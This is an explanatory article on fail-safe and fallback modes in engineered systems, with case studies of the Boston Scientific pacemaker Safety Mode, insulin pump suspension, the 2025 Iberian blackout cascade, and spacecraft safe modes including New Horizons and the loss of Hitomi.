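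Safety Mode is usually fail-degraded for a patient whose heart still beats adequately. Boston Scientific (2026) warns that it may worsen heart failure because it no longer coordinates the upper and lower chambers. Safety Mode can be fail-unsafe for a patient who depends on pacing.

Boston Scientific could have known this before the Accolade recall. The Heart Rhythm Society describes the same sequence of resets in an earlier family of Boston Scientific pacemakers, which the company warned about in 2021. According to *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (2025), the company said in 2023 that Safety Mode could pause pacing for about 20 seconds and that three pacemaker-dependent patients had died.

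In the full study, Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues compared reports of harm from Safety Mode with those from the back-up modes of two rivals, Abbott and Medtronic. Withheld pulses featured in 204 (58%) of the fainting episodes linked to Safety Mode and in none of those linked to the rival modes. Such reports are incomplete and can't give the true rate of harm. But the difference is large enough to suggest that Safety Mode's settings, especially its high sensitivity, were at fault and that a safer back-up mode was possible.

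Removing a pacemaker that is in Safety Mode also carries some risk. Surgeons often use an electric current to cut tissue and seal blood vessels, and the pacemaker can register this current as heartbeats. Unipolar pacing also works only while the pacemaker's metal case touches the body, so the pulses may stop when the surgeon lifts the device out. Boston Scientific told surgeons to expect both problems.

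### The Accolade recall and its repairs

The December 2024 notice covered about 203,000 devices, with 697 confirmed malfunctions and two deaths. The fault had affected 0.4% to 2% of them after nine years, depending on the model. As with the HVAD, the company advised against replacing every device. It recommended early replacement for patients whom Safety Mode could harm, once their battery had four years or less left.

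About 70% of the Safety Mode events happened during checks in a clinic, because communicating with the programmer uses a lot of power. Staff there can at least help a patient who collapses. Checking less often would have reduced these events, but doctors would have found other problems later.

In August 2025 the company released a software update for the whole Accolade family, more than a million devices according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*. The update tests the battery and switches off wireless communication if the battery's resistance gets too high. This is a much better response to a weak battery than Safety Mode, because the patient loses remote monitoring but keeps normal pacing.

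According to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, the update did not switch off wireless communication in every situation, and a nearby magnet could make it do so unnecessarily. The battery warning may also be too sensitive, which could lead surgeons to replace devices too early. A second update in March 2026 corrected the first two problems, but Boston Scientific was still working on the battery test.

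FDA's *Pacemaker Recall*, the notice for the December 2024 action, reported 832 injuries and two deaths. By 18 March 2026, the reported totals had risen to 2,557 serious injuries and four deaths. Many of the injuries were probably early replacements, which Boston Scientific calls the most common outcome, but an operation to replace a pacemaker is still a harm even if the patient recovers fully.

### Stopping insulin for two hours

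When a patient's blood sugar is low, stopping an insulin pump for a short time is safer than letting it run. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so the pump supplies a small amount continuously and extra doses at meals. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and occasionally death. Hypoglycaemia is especially dangerous at night because the person may sleep through the warning signs.

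Some insulin pumps receive readings from a glucose sensor under the skin and can suspend insulin when the reading falls below a set level. The main trial of this feature was ASPIRE In-Home, which Richard Bergenstal and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. They randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes and a record of night-time hypoglycaemia to two groups. Both groups used a pump with a sensor for three months, but only one group's pumps could suspend insulin automatically.

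| Result | With automatic suspension | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 121 | 126 |
| Night-time low-glucose events per patient per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Patients with severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 4 |
| Patients with ketoacidosis | 0 | 0 |

The main measure combined how low the glucose fell with how long it stayed low, and it was 37.5% lower at night with automatic suspension. Average glucose over the three months hardly changed in either group, so the improvement did not come with higher blood sugar overall. Severe hypoglycaemia was also less common with automatic suspension, but four cases are too few to rule out chance. The trial selected people who often had low glucose at night, so others would probably benefit less.

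The pump in the trial suspended insulin for at most two hours unless the user intervened. Insulin already under the skin keeps working after delivery stops, so both the benefit and the harm of stopping come gradually. Pumps use only fast-acting insulin, so the patient has no long-acting reserve. Without insulin, the body breaks down fat and produces acids called ketones. Over several hours this can develop into ketoacidosis, which can be fatal.

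Suppose the effect of the insulin halves every hour after the pump stops. This is a simplified model, but it shows what the time limit does:

| Time since suspension | Insulin effect if delivery stays off | Insulin effect if delivery resumes after 2 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 hours | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 81% |
| 8 hours | Less than 1% | 99% |

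The time limit also protects against a faulty sensor. If the sensor reads low when the patient's blood sugar is high, a suspension with no limit could leave a sleeping patient without insulin all night. With the limit, the patient misses two hours of background insulin, which usually causes high blood sugar in the morning but not an emergency.

Restarting can also be the wrong action. In the trial, patients' glucose averaged 93 milligrams per decilitre after 1,438 full two-hour suspensions at night, above the usual hypoglycaemia threshold of 70. But the standard deviation was 41, so glucose was probably still below 70 in a substantial minority of cases when the insulin resumed. The pump sounds an alarm when it suspends delivery so that the patient can eat some sugar, which works faster than withholding insulin, and the two-hour limit is meant for nights when the alarm wakes nobody.

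## The Iberian blackout of 2025: protective disconnection that spread

When a power station disconnects from the grid to protect itself, the other stations have to make up for it, and those that cannot may disconnect too. On 28 April 2025, a chain of such disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in 27 seconds. More than 50 million people lost power, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the official investigation in the trade magazine POWER.

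### Why a grid has to balance at every moment

The wires of a grid store almost no energy. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the difference comes at first from the heavy spinning rotors in the power stations, which slow down as they give up energy. These rotors turn in step, or in synchronism, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 Hz in Europe. A shortage of power therefore lowers the frequency everywhere on the grid.

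How fast it falls depends on the inertia constant H, which is the energy stored in the rotors divided by the rated power of the generators. If H is 3 seconds, the rotors hold as much energy as the generators produce in 3 seconds at full output. Let S be the total rated power, f₀ the normal frequency and ΔP the shortfall. The rotors store an energy of HS, and this energy is proportional to the square of their speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of it. The initial rate of change of frequency is therefore

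df/dt = −ΔP × f₀ / (2HS)

Suppose a 25 GW system with an inertia constant of 3 seconds loses 2.5 GW of generation. The frequency falls at 2.5 × 50 / (2 × 3 × 25) = 0.83 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz after 1.2 seconds if nothing responds.

Normally, other generators raise their output within seconds and neighbouring countries send more power. But a station already at its limit can't produce more. Turbines can also be damaged by running too slowly, so stations disconnect when the frequency gets low enough. Each disconnection increases the shortfall for the remaining stations. A spurious trip on a weakened grid can therefore cause another trip, not just lost production as at a chemical plant.

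### Cutting off some customers to keep the rest

The last automatic defence is load shedding, in which relays disconnect blocks of customers as the frequency falls past set levels. In the example, suppose the relays disconnect 1.25 GW of demand at 49.0 Hz and another 1.25 GW at 48.8 Hz. The first stage halves the shortfall, so the frequency falls half as fast. It reaches 48.8 Hz about half a second later, and the second stage stops the fall. Nine-tenths of the demand is still supplied.

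Spain's scheme has more stages. According to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025), the scheme first disconnects the pumps that fill hydroelectric reservoirs, at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz. These pumps can stop for an hour or two without inconveniencing anyone. The scheme then disconnects customers in six steps between 49.0 and 48.0 Hz.

This deliberate partial stop makes sense because a fully stopped grid is hard to restart. Most large power stations need outside electricity to start, so engineers begin with a few hydroelectric plants that can start alone, build small islands of supply around them and join the islands together. POWER reports that in 2025 this process failed in several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energize those regions from their neighbours. Operators had restored about half of Spanish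 demand by 22:30, ten hours after the collapse. In *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, González (2026) reports the regulator's warning that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process.

Load shedding answers a shortage of power. The Iberian blackout began with a different problem, too high a voltage.

### How the voltage rose

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A long line that carries little power supplies more reactive power than it absorbs. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) points out that voltage is mainly a local matter, while frequency disturbances spread through the whole system. The abnormal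 voltages of 28 April stayed mostly within Spain and Portugal.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and POWER's account give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
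| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation affects the whole continental grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages in Spain begin to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW in all |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, at least 928 MW in all |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
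| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses |

The operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but this left the grid's lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. The oscillations had also pulled the voltage down at times, and the operators had responded by disconnecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had to reconnect these by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff could not connect the rest in time.

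The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had also decided to start another gas-fired station in Andalusia to help control the voltage. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) gives the station's start-up time as an hour and a half, and the blackout happened before the station was running.

Most renewable plants in Spain could not help control the voltage either, because the rules had them run at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the power they produced. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate the effect in *The Iberian Blackout*, using a power factor of 0.98, at which a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of ordinary power. In the minute before the first trip, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, so they absorbed about 100 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power)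 less, just when the grid needed them to absorb more.

The transformer near Granada was absorbing 165 MVAr when it tripped, so its loss probably raised the voltage more than all the reductions in that minute had. The next plants to trip had also been absorbing reactive power. Each plant disconnected to protect itself from the high voltage, which raised the voltage further for the plants still connected.

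### The last five seconds

While Spain was still synchronised with the rest of Europe, power from France made up for the lost generation. By the government's figures, imports peaked at 3,807 MW before synchronism was lost. Within a second, the flow had reversed and Spain was exporting almost 5,600 MW. Protective relays opened the lines to France soon afterwards. This was also a protective disconnection, and Red Eléctrica credits it with saving the French system and making the later restoration faster.

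The direct-current link kept exporting about 1,000 MW for another two and a half seconds from a grid that was running out of power. Operators had set it to send a constant amount to damp the oscillations, and it had no function to reduce the flow when the frequency fell.

The frequency dropped from 49.0 to 48.0 Hz in 1.44 seconds, passing the thresholds for all six stages of load shedding. This rate, about 0.7 Hz a second, is close to that in the worked example, but here load shedding was reducing the shortfall while further trips increased it. The fall slowed for about half a second, then sped up again as more stations tripped. In the last second or so, the rate was about 2 Hz a second. Four of the last generators to trip were nuclear, and their reactors needed emergency power for cooling because they had lost the grid supply.

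Doubling the grid's inertia would have halved the rate at which the frequency fell, but the voltage would still have disconnected generators. POWER reports that in the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal lost synchronism even with more inertia. Some commentators blamed a lack of inertia, because solar panels have no rotors, but *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* estimates the Iberian inertia constant at 2.19 to 2.69 seconds, and Red Eléctrica says it was above the 2 seconds that ENTSO-E recommends.

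### Which plants disconnected too early?

A plant has to be able to disconnect because a high enough voltage destroys insulation and electronics, but there is dispute about when it should do so. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Older Spanish generators had to stay connected up to 435 kV and newer ones up to 440 kV, so the older ones could disconnect just above a voltage at which the grid was allowed to operate.

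Red Eléctrica judged the early trips one by one:

| Place | Power lost | Voltage on the grid side | Red Eléctrica's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granada | 355 MW | 417.9 kV | Inappropriate |
| Badajoz, two 400 kV substations | 845 MW | 430–434 kV at the last readings | Inappropriate, except for one group of solar panels without grid-side data |
| Seville | 550 MW | Not stated | Inappropriate |
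| Cáceres | 37.5 MW | About 241 kV, on the 220 kV grid | Inappropriate |
| Segovia, Huelva and a 220 kV substation in Badajoz | 129 MW | No adequate data | None |

The Granada case is the clearest, because the grid voltage of 417.9 kV was within every limit. The relay that tripped the transformer was on the other side, connected to the plant's own 220 kV network. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer was still set to boost the voltage there after the earlier dips, and did not adjust fast enough when the grid voltage recovered. The relay may therefore have measured a real overvoltage and tripped as its owner had set it to. The plant should still have stayed connected, because the rules apply at the point where it connects to the transmission grid.

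The evidence for Badajoz is less clear. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) presents the panel's readings of 430 to 434 kV, which are below both thresholds. Modern Power Systems reports 435.4 kV at the moment of one trip, but adds that the trip may already have affected the reading. Under the older rule, a plant was entitled to disconnect at 435.4 kV but not at 434 kV.

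The panel broadly supports Red Eléctrica's criticism of the plants, though Red Eléctrica had an interest in blaming them. Many protection settings broke the applicable rules or did not suit the system's needs, and some plants tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief voltage spike pass.

By contrast, the government's report describes the later trips as expected, because the voltage had passed what plants had to withstand. It dates this from 12:33:18.38, when a plant disconnected at 443.8 kV. That judgement may be too generous, because a 2020 ministerial order, according to Red Eléctrica, requires plants to withstand 440 kV for at least an hour and up to 480 kV briefly. Any plant covered by the order should have stayed connected at 443.8 kV, at least for a moment.

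Even plants that followed the rules could take part in the cascade, because a few early trips can push the voltage to a level at which other plants are permitted to disconnect. Suppose, for illustration, that the grid is at 431 kV, and five plants have relays set to trip at 431, 433, 435, 437 and 439 kV. Each plant that disconnects raises the voltage by 2 kV, so the first trip sets off the second, and so on until all five have disconnected and the voltage is 441 kV. If the first two relays had been set at 440 kV, none of the plants would have disconnected.

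### Did load shedding make it worse?

Load shedding very probably raised the voltage further, but it did not start the cascade. When customers disconnect, the lines that served them carry less power and absorb less reactive power. Red Eléctrica says that shedding spread the voltage problem to the northern half of the country, whereas the early plant trips had affected mainly the south. The government's report, as Enlit summarises it, says only that shedding may have contributed.

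The timing limits how far load shedding can be blamed. The first pumps disconnected at about 12:33:20.2, more than half a second after synchronism was lost and nearly two seconds after the reading of 443.8 kV. Later readings were higher, with 465 kV at one plant and 485 kV on one line. These readings cannot show how much of the rise came from shedding, because they come from different places and generators were still tripping, which also raised the voltage.

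POWER reports that the load shedding worked as designed. The relays disconnected customers because the frequency was low, and they could not take voltage into account. The panel recommended updating the defence plans to deal with fast voltage changes. Leaving out load shedding would not have helped much, because the shortage of power was real by then and the frequency would have fallen even faster. A better scheme might disconnect customers and absorb reactive power at the same time.

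Europe's incident scale also did not count the overvoltage behind the blackout as a violation. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, notes that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. The scale counts a high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds.

### Who should have controlled the voltage?

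The Spanish government, Red Eléctrica and the generating companies agree that Spain did not have enough voltage control that day, but they disagree about who was at fault.

The government blames both the operator and the generators. pv magazine quotes Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible for energy, as saying Red Eléctrica had enough stations available but, the day before the blackout, did not schedule all the ones it needed. The government also says that conventional stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have and that some plants disconnected improperly.

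Red Eléctrica holds the generators responsible. In its report, the company says that conventional power stations did not control the voltage as required, and it lists the improper trips among the causes. It again denied wrongdoing after the panel's final report came out, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

The large generating companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that their association's president, Marina Serrano, accused the operator of ignoring repeated warnings about voltage control and of running the system with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from machines whose rotors turn in step with the grid.

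There is evidence for both complaints. On the evening before the blackout, a station in Andalusia that was due to run all the next day became unavailable. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day, according to Gouverneur. In support of the other complaint, the panel found that several large conventional generators met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly generators had to respond and imposed no financial penalty for falling short.

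The effects of these failures add together, so establishing one does not disprove the other. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Spain could have had that reserve if more stations had been running or if those running had performed better. The panel's report leaves liability to the national authorities, as assigning it was outside the panel's mandate.

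### Ride-through

The main remedy for cascading trips is ride-through, a requirement that equipment tolerate a disturbance of a given size for a given time before it may disconnect. The Spanish order of 2020, for example, requires equipment to tolerate 440 kV for an hour and up to 480 kV briefly. The requirement sets time limits because damage from overvoltage depends on both its size and its duration. A short tolerance also gives other equipment time to correct the voltage.

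Ride-through requires a plant's owner to accept some risk for the benefit of everyone else. The government's report describes a plant that was still connected on 28 April when the frequency had fallen to 46.15 Hz, far below the 47.5 Hz that generators must withstand. The voltage at its connection had reached 469.3 kV. Its operator said that trying to hold the voltage down had overheated the plant's steam condenser. An owner who considered only the plant would set the relays to trip much earlier, and would usually be right to, because most disturbances pass without a blackout whether or not one plant disconnects.

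But the tolerance must have a limit, because a generator that burns out is lost to the grid for months, and engineers need intact power stations to restore the supply. Red Eléctrica argues that owners had set their plants to disconnect at the highest voltage they were legally required to withstand. The rule requires a plant to stay connected up to 435 kV, but does not require it to disconnect just above that. The company wants relays set at least 2% above the required level, or with a sufficient delay, to allow for errors in measurement.

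Tolerance must also be combined with a way to lower the voltage, or the plants will all reach their limits a little later. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only generators, direct-current links and fast electronic devices could have acted. They propose software that calculates, before anything trips, whether losing one plant would push the voltage at others past their relay settings. In their simulations, it flagged every event that caused a second trip. However, the software requires the relay settings, and on 28 April the operators could not even monitor most small solar installations.

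### Data centres that leave the grid

A large customer that disconnects to protect itself causes the opposite imbalance, an excess of supply. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reviewed the event in a January 2025 report. A fault on a high-voltage line caused six brief voltage dips in less than a minute and a half as automatic switches repeatedly reconnected the line. Many of the data centres had equipment that counted such dips and, after three within a minute, moved the computers to backup power until staff reconnected them by hand.

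This is a sensible way for a data centre to fail, since its computers keep running and its power supplies avoid further dips. But the grid suddenly lost a load as large as the output of a big power station, and no grid operator had ordered it. The voltage rose, and operators had to bring it back down. The frequency rose only slightly because the eastern North American grid is so large. In the 25 GW system of the worked example, losing 1,500 MW of demand would raise the frequency by 0.5 Hz a second, and the rise in voltage could start disconnecting generators as it did in Spain.

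Ride-through rules for generators are further advanced than those for customers. In July 2025 the US energy regulator approved a NERC standard that makes ride-through mandatory for large solar, wind and battery plants. For data centres, NERC issued an alert in September 2025 with recommendations on how grid companies should study, connect and operate large loads. Companies had to respond to the alert but did not have to follow its recommendations. Data centres are harder to regulate partly because NERC's standards bind the owners and operators of the grid and its power stations, while a data centre has traditionally been only a customer.

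A data centre has more reason than most power stations to disconnect early, because a voltage dip that damages its servers can interrupt services for many other people. But it also has batteries, which could power it through a dip and let it reconnect automatically within seconds or minutes. If many data centres share a grid, they would need to reconnect gradually, because 1,500 MW of demand returning at once would itself disturb the grid.

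## Spacecraft safe mode: a state between working and shut down

A spacecraft with a serious fault enters safe mode. It stops its scientific work, keeps a few essential systems running and waits for people on Earth to restore normal operation, much as the data centres in Virginia ran on backup power until staff reconnected them.

Switching a spacecraft off completely would probably mean losing it. It needs power to preserve its computers' memory and to receive commands by radio. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* adds that sunlit surfaces get extremely hot and shaded ones extremely cold, so something has to control the temperature. If the fuel freezes, the spacecraft can no longer turn, and its antenna eventually stops pointing at Earth, so nobody can send it a command to switch anything back on.

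### What safe mode does

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs many of the agency's planetary missions. Its design guidance, JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), asks for a safe state that the spacecraft can hold for about two weeks without help. The details vary, but the usual steps are:

1. Cancel the commands in progress and switch off the instruments and other non-essential equipment.
2. Turn to a position that keeps temperatures within limits and, on a solar-powered spacecraft, points the panels at the Sun.
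3. Switch to an antenna with a wide beam, which needs less accurate pointing but carries data slowly.
4. Run only the essential programs and wait for instructions.

If these aims conflict, JPL puts protecting the hardware first, receiving commands second and transmitting third. Ranking receiving above transmitting makes sense because engineers may be able to repair a silent spacecraft that still receives commands, but they could only monitor one that transmits and cannot receive.

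Cassini, which orbited Saturn, also had a timer that restarted whenever a command arrived. If several days passed without one, the software treated the radio link as failed. According to Morgan, the spacecraft would enter safe mode and wait 15 hours for a command, then swap radio parts one group at a time, waiting five to seven hours between swaps. If no swap restored contact, it would switch to the other main computer and begin again.

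Turning a spacecraft for safe mode can use fuel, and a solar-powered craft drains its battery until its panels face the Sun. The larger drawback of safe mode is usually lost observations. In October 2016 Juno, which orbits Jupiter, entered safe mode just before a close pass over the planet. A software monitor had restarted its computer, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Mission Exits Safe Mode, Performs Trim Maneuver*. Juno was back to normal six days later, but its next close pass was scheduled for 11 December, according to JPL's *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby*.

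Under JPL's guidance, entering safe mode by mistake must not endanger the spacecraft or the mission, except during critical events. A mistaken entry then means lost time and data, so designers can let many kinds of fault trigger safe mode.

### New Horizons, ten days from Pluto

NASA's New Horizons probe travelled for nine and a half years to reach Pluto and could fly past it only once. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the closest approach, controllers lost its signal. The probe's main computer had been compressing old images while storing the commands for the flyby. Spaceflight Now's *New Horizons back in business after weekend scare* (2015) quotes the project manager, Glen Fountain, as saying the two tasks together overloaded the processor. The probe switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode. NASA found no fault in the hardware or software and blamed a timing flaw in the commands.

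*New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports that the signal returned within 90 minutes. The recovery, however, took three days. Nautilus' *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, an extract from a book co-written by mission leader Alan Stern, explains why. The restart had erased the flyby commands from the main computer, along with supporting files that engineers had been loading since December. A signal took nine hours to reach the probe and return, so engineers had time for only three rounds of commands before the flyby sequence had to start on 7 July.

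The first round restored fast communications. The second moved the probe back to its main computer, which nobody had ever done in flight, and the third reloaded the files. Engineers tested every procedure on a simulator before sending it and needed a second simulator, built years earlier as a backup, to finish in time. They were ready four hours before the deadline.

The mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned between 4 and 16 July. According to Stern, later, closer observations made up for all of them except a sensitive search for unknown moons.

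If the computer had restarted a few days later, New Horizons would have been in its "Encounter State", in which a fault did not suspend the commands. *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*, by Rogers and Flanigan, describes this state, which ran from seven days before the closest approach to two days after it. After a fault, the computer would restart and rejoin the timeline, which Fountain said would take about seven minutes. Both computers held the flyby commands in memory that survives a restart. Engineers had also scheduled every essential observation more than once, far enough apart that one restart could not spoil every attempt.

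The team chose the starting date for Encounter State by working back from the flyby. Nearly all the essential observations fell within a few days of the closest approach. If a fault put the probe into safe mode just before Encounter State began, the team needed enough time to diagnose it, fix it and restart the sequence before those observations. The real recovery took three days, so a fault then would have left about four days to spare before the closest approach. That margin looks reasonable, though it would have been smaller without the second simulator.

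New Horizons could have used the Encounter State rules for its whole journey, but they would have brought little benefit for most of that time, because waiting for instructions during the long cruise did almost no harm to the mission. A spacecraft that carries on after a fault may damage itself further or waste fuel before anyone understands the problem.

### Why an orbit insertion must continue

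In October 2013, Juno entered safe mode while flying past the Earth to gain speed. Astronomy's *Juno spacecraft resumes full flight operations on its way to Jupiter* reports that safe mode did not affect Juno's path. Juno was coasting, so the Earth's gravity bent its path whether or not the instruments were on. To enter orbit around a planet, however, a spacecraft has to fire its engine to slow down as it passes. If it is still moving faster than the planet's escape speed when the engine stops, it flies away and normally cannot come back.

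Suppose a spacecraft passes a planet at 30.5 km a second, where the escape speed is 30 km a second, and its engine slows it by 0.1 metres a second every second. To enter orbit, it must lose more than 500 metres a second, which takes about 83 minutes. If a fault cancels the burn after 50 minutes, the spacecraft has lost only 300 metres a second, so it flies away from the planet and does not return. If the computer instead restarts the engine after five minutes and extends the burn by about the same time, the spacecraft still enters orbit, although a less efficient one. These numbers are illustrative and based on a constant escape speed, but Cassini's burn at Saturn in 2004 took a similar time, 96 minutes.

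JPL's guidance gives orbit insertion as its example of a critical event, in which finishing on time has priority over the spacecraft's safety. The rules for handling faults change accordingly:

| | Normal operation | Critical event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main aim after a fault | A safe state that lasts about two weeks | Completing the event on time |
| Commands that conflict with the fault response | The computer cancels them and does not restart them | The computer pauses them, deals with the fault, then continues |
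| Fault checks | Normally all on | Engineers may switch some off to prevent false alarms |
| Harmless false alarms | A requirement | A goal |

For some severe responses, such as cancelling a critical sequence, JPL also requires two independent detections if a faulty sensor could otherwise trigger the response. This works like 2oo2 voting in shutdown circuits, which causes few false trips but misses more real faults. That trade-off would rarely be acceptable for a dangerous reaction in a chemical plant, but it suits an orbit insertion because a false trip could lose the mission, while some of the missed faults might do no serious harm before the burn ends.

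Controllers could not have made these decisions for Cassini during its burn. A radio signal took 84 minutes to travel between Saturn and the Earth, so a response to a fault in the first minute would have arrived more than an hour after the burn was due to end. Spaceflight Now reported that Cassini carried the whole sequence on board and that controllers had loaded their last command about three days earlier. It also reported that Cassini had turned its main antenna forward as a shield against dust, so controllers could not see the usual data. During the burn they could follow only the change in the frequency of its radio signal, which showed how quickly it was slowing down.

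Not every main-engine burn is critical. In the month it entered safe mode at Jupiter, Juno was due to fire its main engine to shorten its orbit from 53 days to 14. Two valves had behaved oddly, so managers postponed the burn and later cancelled it. They could do this because Juno was already in orbit and could do its work from the 53-day orbit, though more slowly.

### How Hitomi lost its bearings

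The Japanese X-ray observatory Hitomi had a safe mode that used thrusters, and the thrusters destroyed it. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts its cost at $273 million. The space agency's investigation, JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), pieced together the events of 26 March 2016 from incomplete data and simulations. Most of these times are estimates:

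| Time in Japan | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 03:22 | Hitomi finishes turning to a new target, out of contact with the ground |
| 04:10 | Its star tracker starts to send data, then drops out |
| 04:14 | The tracker returns, but the software rejects its data |
| 05:49 to 10:04 | Three ground contacts show that the satellite is pointing the wrong way |
| 10:06 to 10:10 | Hitomi enters its thruster safe mode |
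| 10:37 | The satellite breaks up |

Hitomi used gyroscopes to measure how fast it was turning. Gyroscopes have a small error that builds up over time, so the software estimated the error by comparing their readings with the positions of stars. After each turn, the estimate jumped to a high value and then settled as star data came in. JAXA had accepted this jump because it let observations begin sooner. This time the star tracker stopped supplying data before the estimate had settled, and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour.

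The satellite was hardly rotating, but its software calculated that it was. The software tried to cancel this rotation with the reaction wheels, heavy spinning wheels that turn a satellite, and this made the satellite start to rotate.

The star tracker was soon measuring the true direction again. But the software ignored the tracker whenever its reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than one degree, because star readings are sometimes noisy. The error in that estimate grew at 21.7 degrees an hour, so it passed one degree in less than three minutes, and the tracker had been out for about four.

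A separate sensor could have shown that the Sun was in the wrong place. The designers did not use it to trigger safe mode because it measured angles accurately only within 20 degrees, while normal observations allowed the Sun to be up to 30 degrees off centre, so it might have caused unnecessary interruptions. The software instead calculated the Sun's position from its own estimate, so the check contained the same error it was meant to detect. Under JPL's 1995 guidance, direct measurements are preferable to calculated ones for this purpose.

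Controllers also had a chance to catch the error. A ground contact first showed low power and odd temperatures nearly five hours before the break-up, but controllers did not identify the problem in time.

### Thrusters that fired the wrong way

The rotation, one turn in about 17 hours, was too slow to damage the structure. But the magnetic coils that normally take momentum out of the reaction wheels also relied on the wrong estimate, so they no longer worked properly. When the wheels reached their limit, the satellite switched to the safe mode that uses thrusters.

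For each correction, the software calculated how long each of four thrusters should fire. It then subtracted the smallest of the four times from all of them, because firing every thruster equally wastes fuel. JAXA gives a simplified example in which thrusters 2 and 4 should fire to produce a turning force in the negative direction. The settings on board had the wrong sign for such corrections:

| Firing time | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
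| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct settings | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong sign | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Wrong sign, after subtracting the smallest | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A thruster cannot fire for a negative time, but the fuel-saving step turned the negative firing times into ordinary ones. The opposite pair of thrusters fired, and the satellite spun faster instead of slowing down. JAXA calculates that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees a second, and the extended arm that held some of the instruments at 90 to 125. These speeds are at least 15,000 times faster than the rotation that safe mode was supposed to stop.

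The wrong settings had been on board for almost four weeks. Extending the arm in February had changed the satellite's balance, so JAXA and its support company decided to update the thruster settings at the same time, although this task was not in the operating plan. An operator doing it for the first time had to copy numbers from one program to another and did not know that the negative ones had to become positive. The programs had no manual. A colleague asked another operator to run the simulator but did not explain that the new settings needed checking, so nobody checked them. JAXA then ordered the upload without confirming that the settings had been checked.

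No one noticed the mistake afterwards, presumably because the reaction wheels did the routine turning. Like a rusted shutdown valve, it was a hidden fault in the fallback. The minimum in JPL's guidance is to plan for one fault at a time, but a hidden fault is already present when the first visible one occurs. The guidance also does not require protection against operator errors, so a satellite could have met the guidance and still been lost in this way.

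### Testing a fallback that is rarely used

Safe mode is rare on a healthy mission. Juno entered it four times in almost nine years at Jupiter, including twice in April 2025, according to Pasadena Now, a local news site. Engineers therefore learn little from normal operation about whether safe mode works. JPL writes that it has seen many backup systems fail to take over when the main system stopped working.

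Rare use alone does not explain Hitomi's loss. Engineers had never moved New Horizons back to its main computer in flight, but the move worked the first time because they had tried the commands on a simulator. Hitomi's operators also had a simulator, and before launch JAXA had simulated thruster control for the period up to the extension of the arm. The February update made those results out of date. A fallback needs a new test after every change that affects it. JAXA's main remedy was to use settings verified before launch where possible, and otherwise to send new ones only after testing them on a simulator or something comparable.

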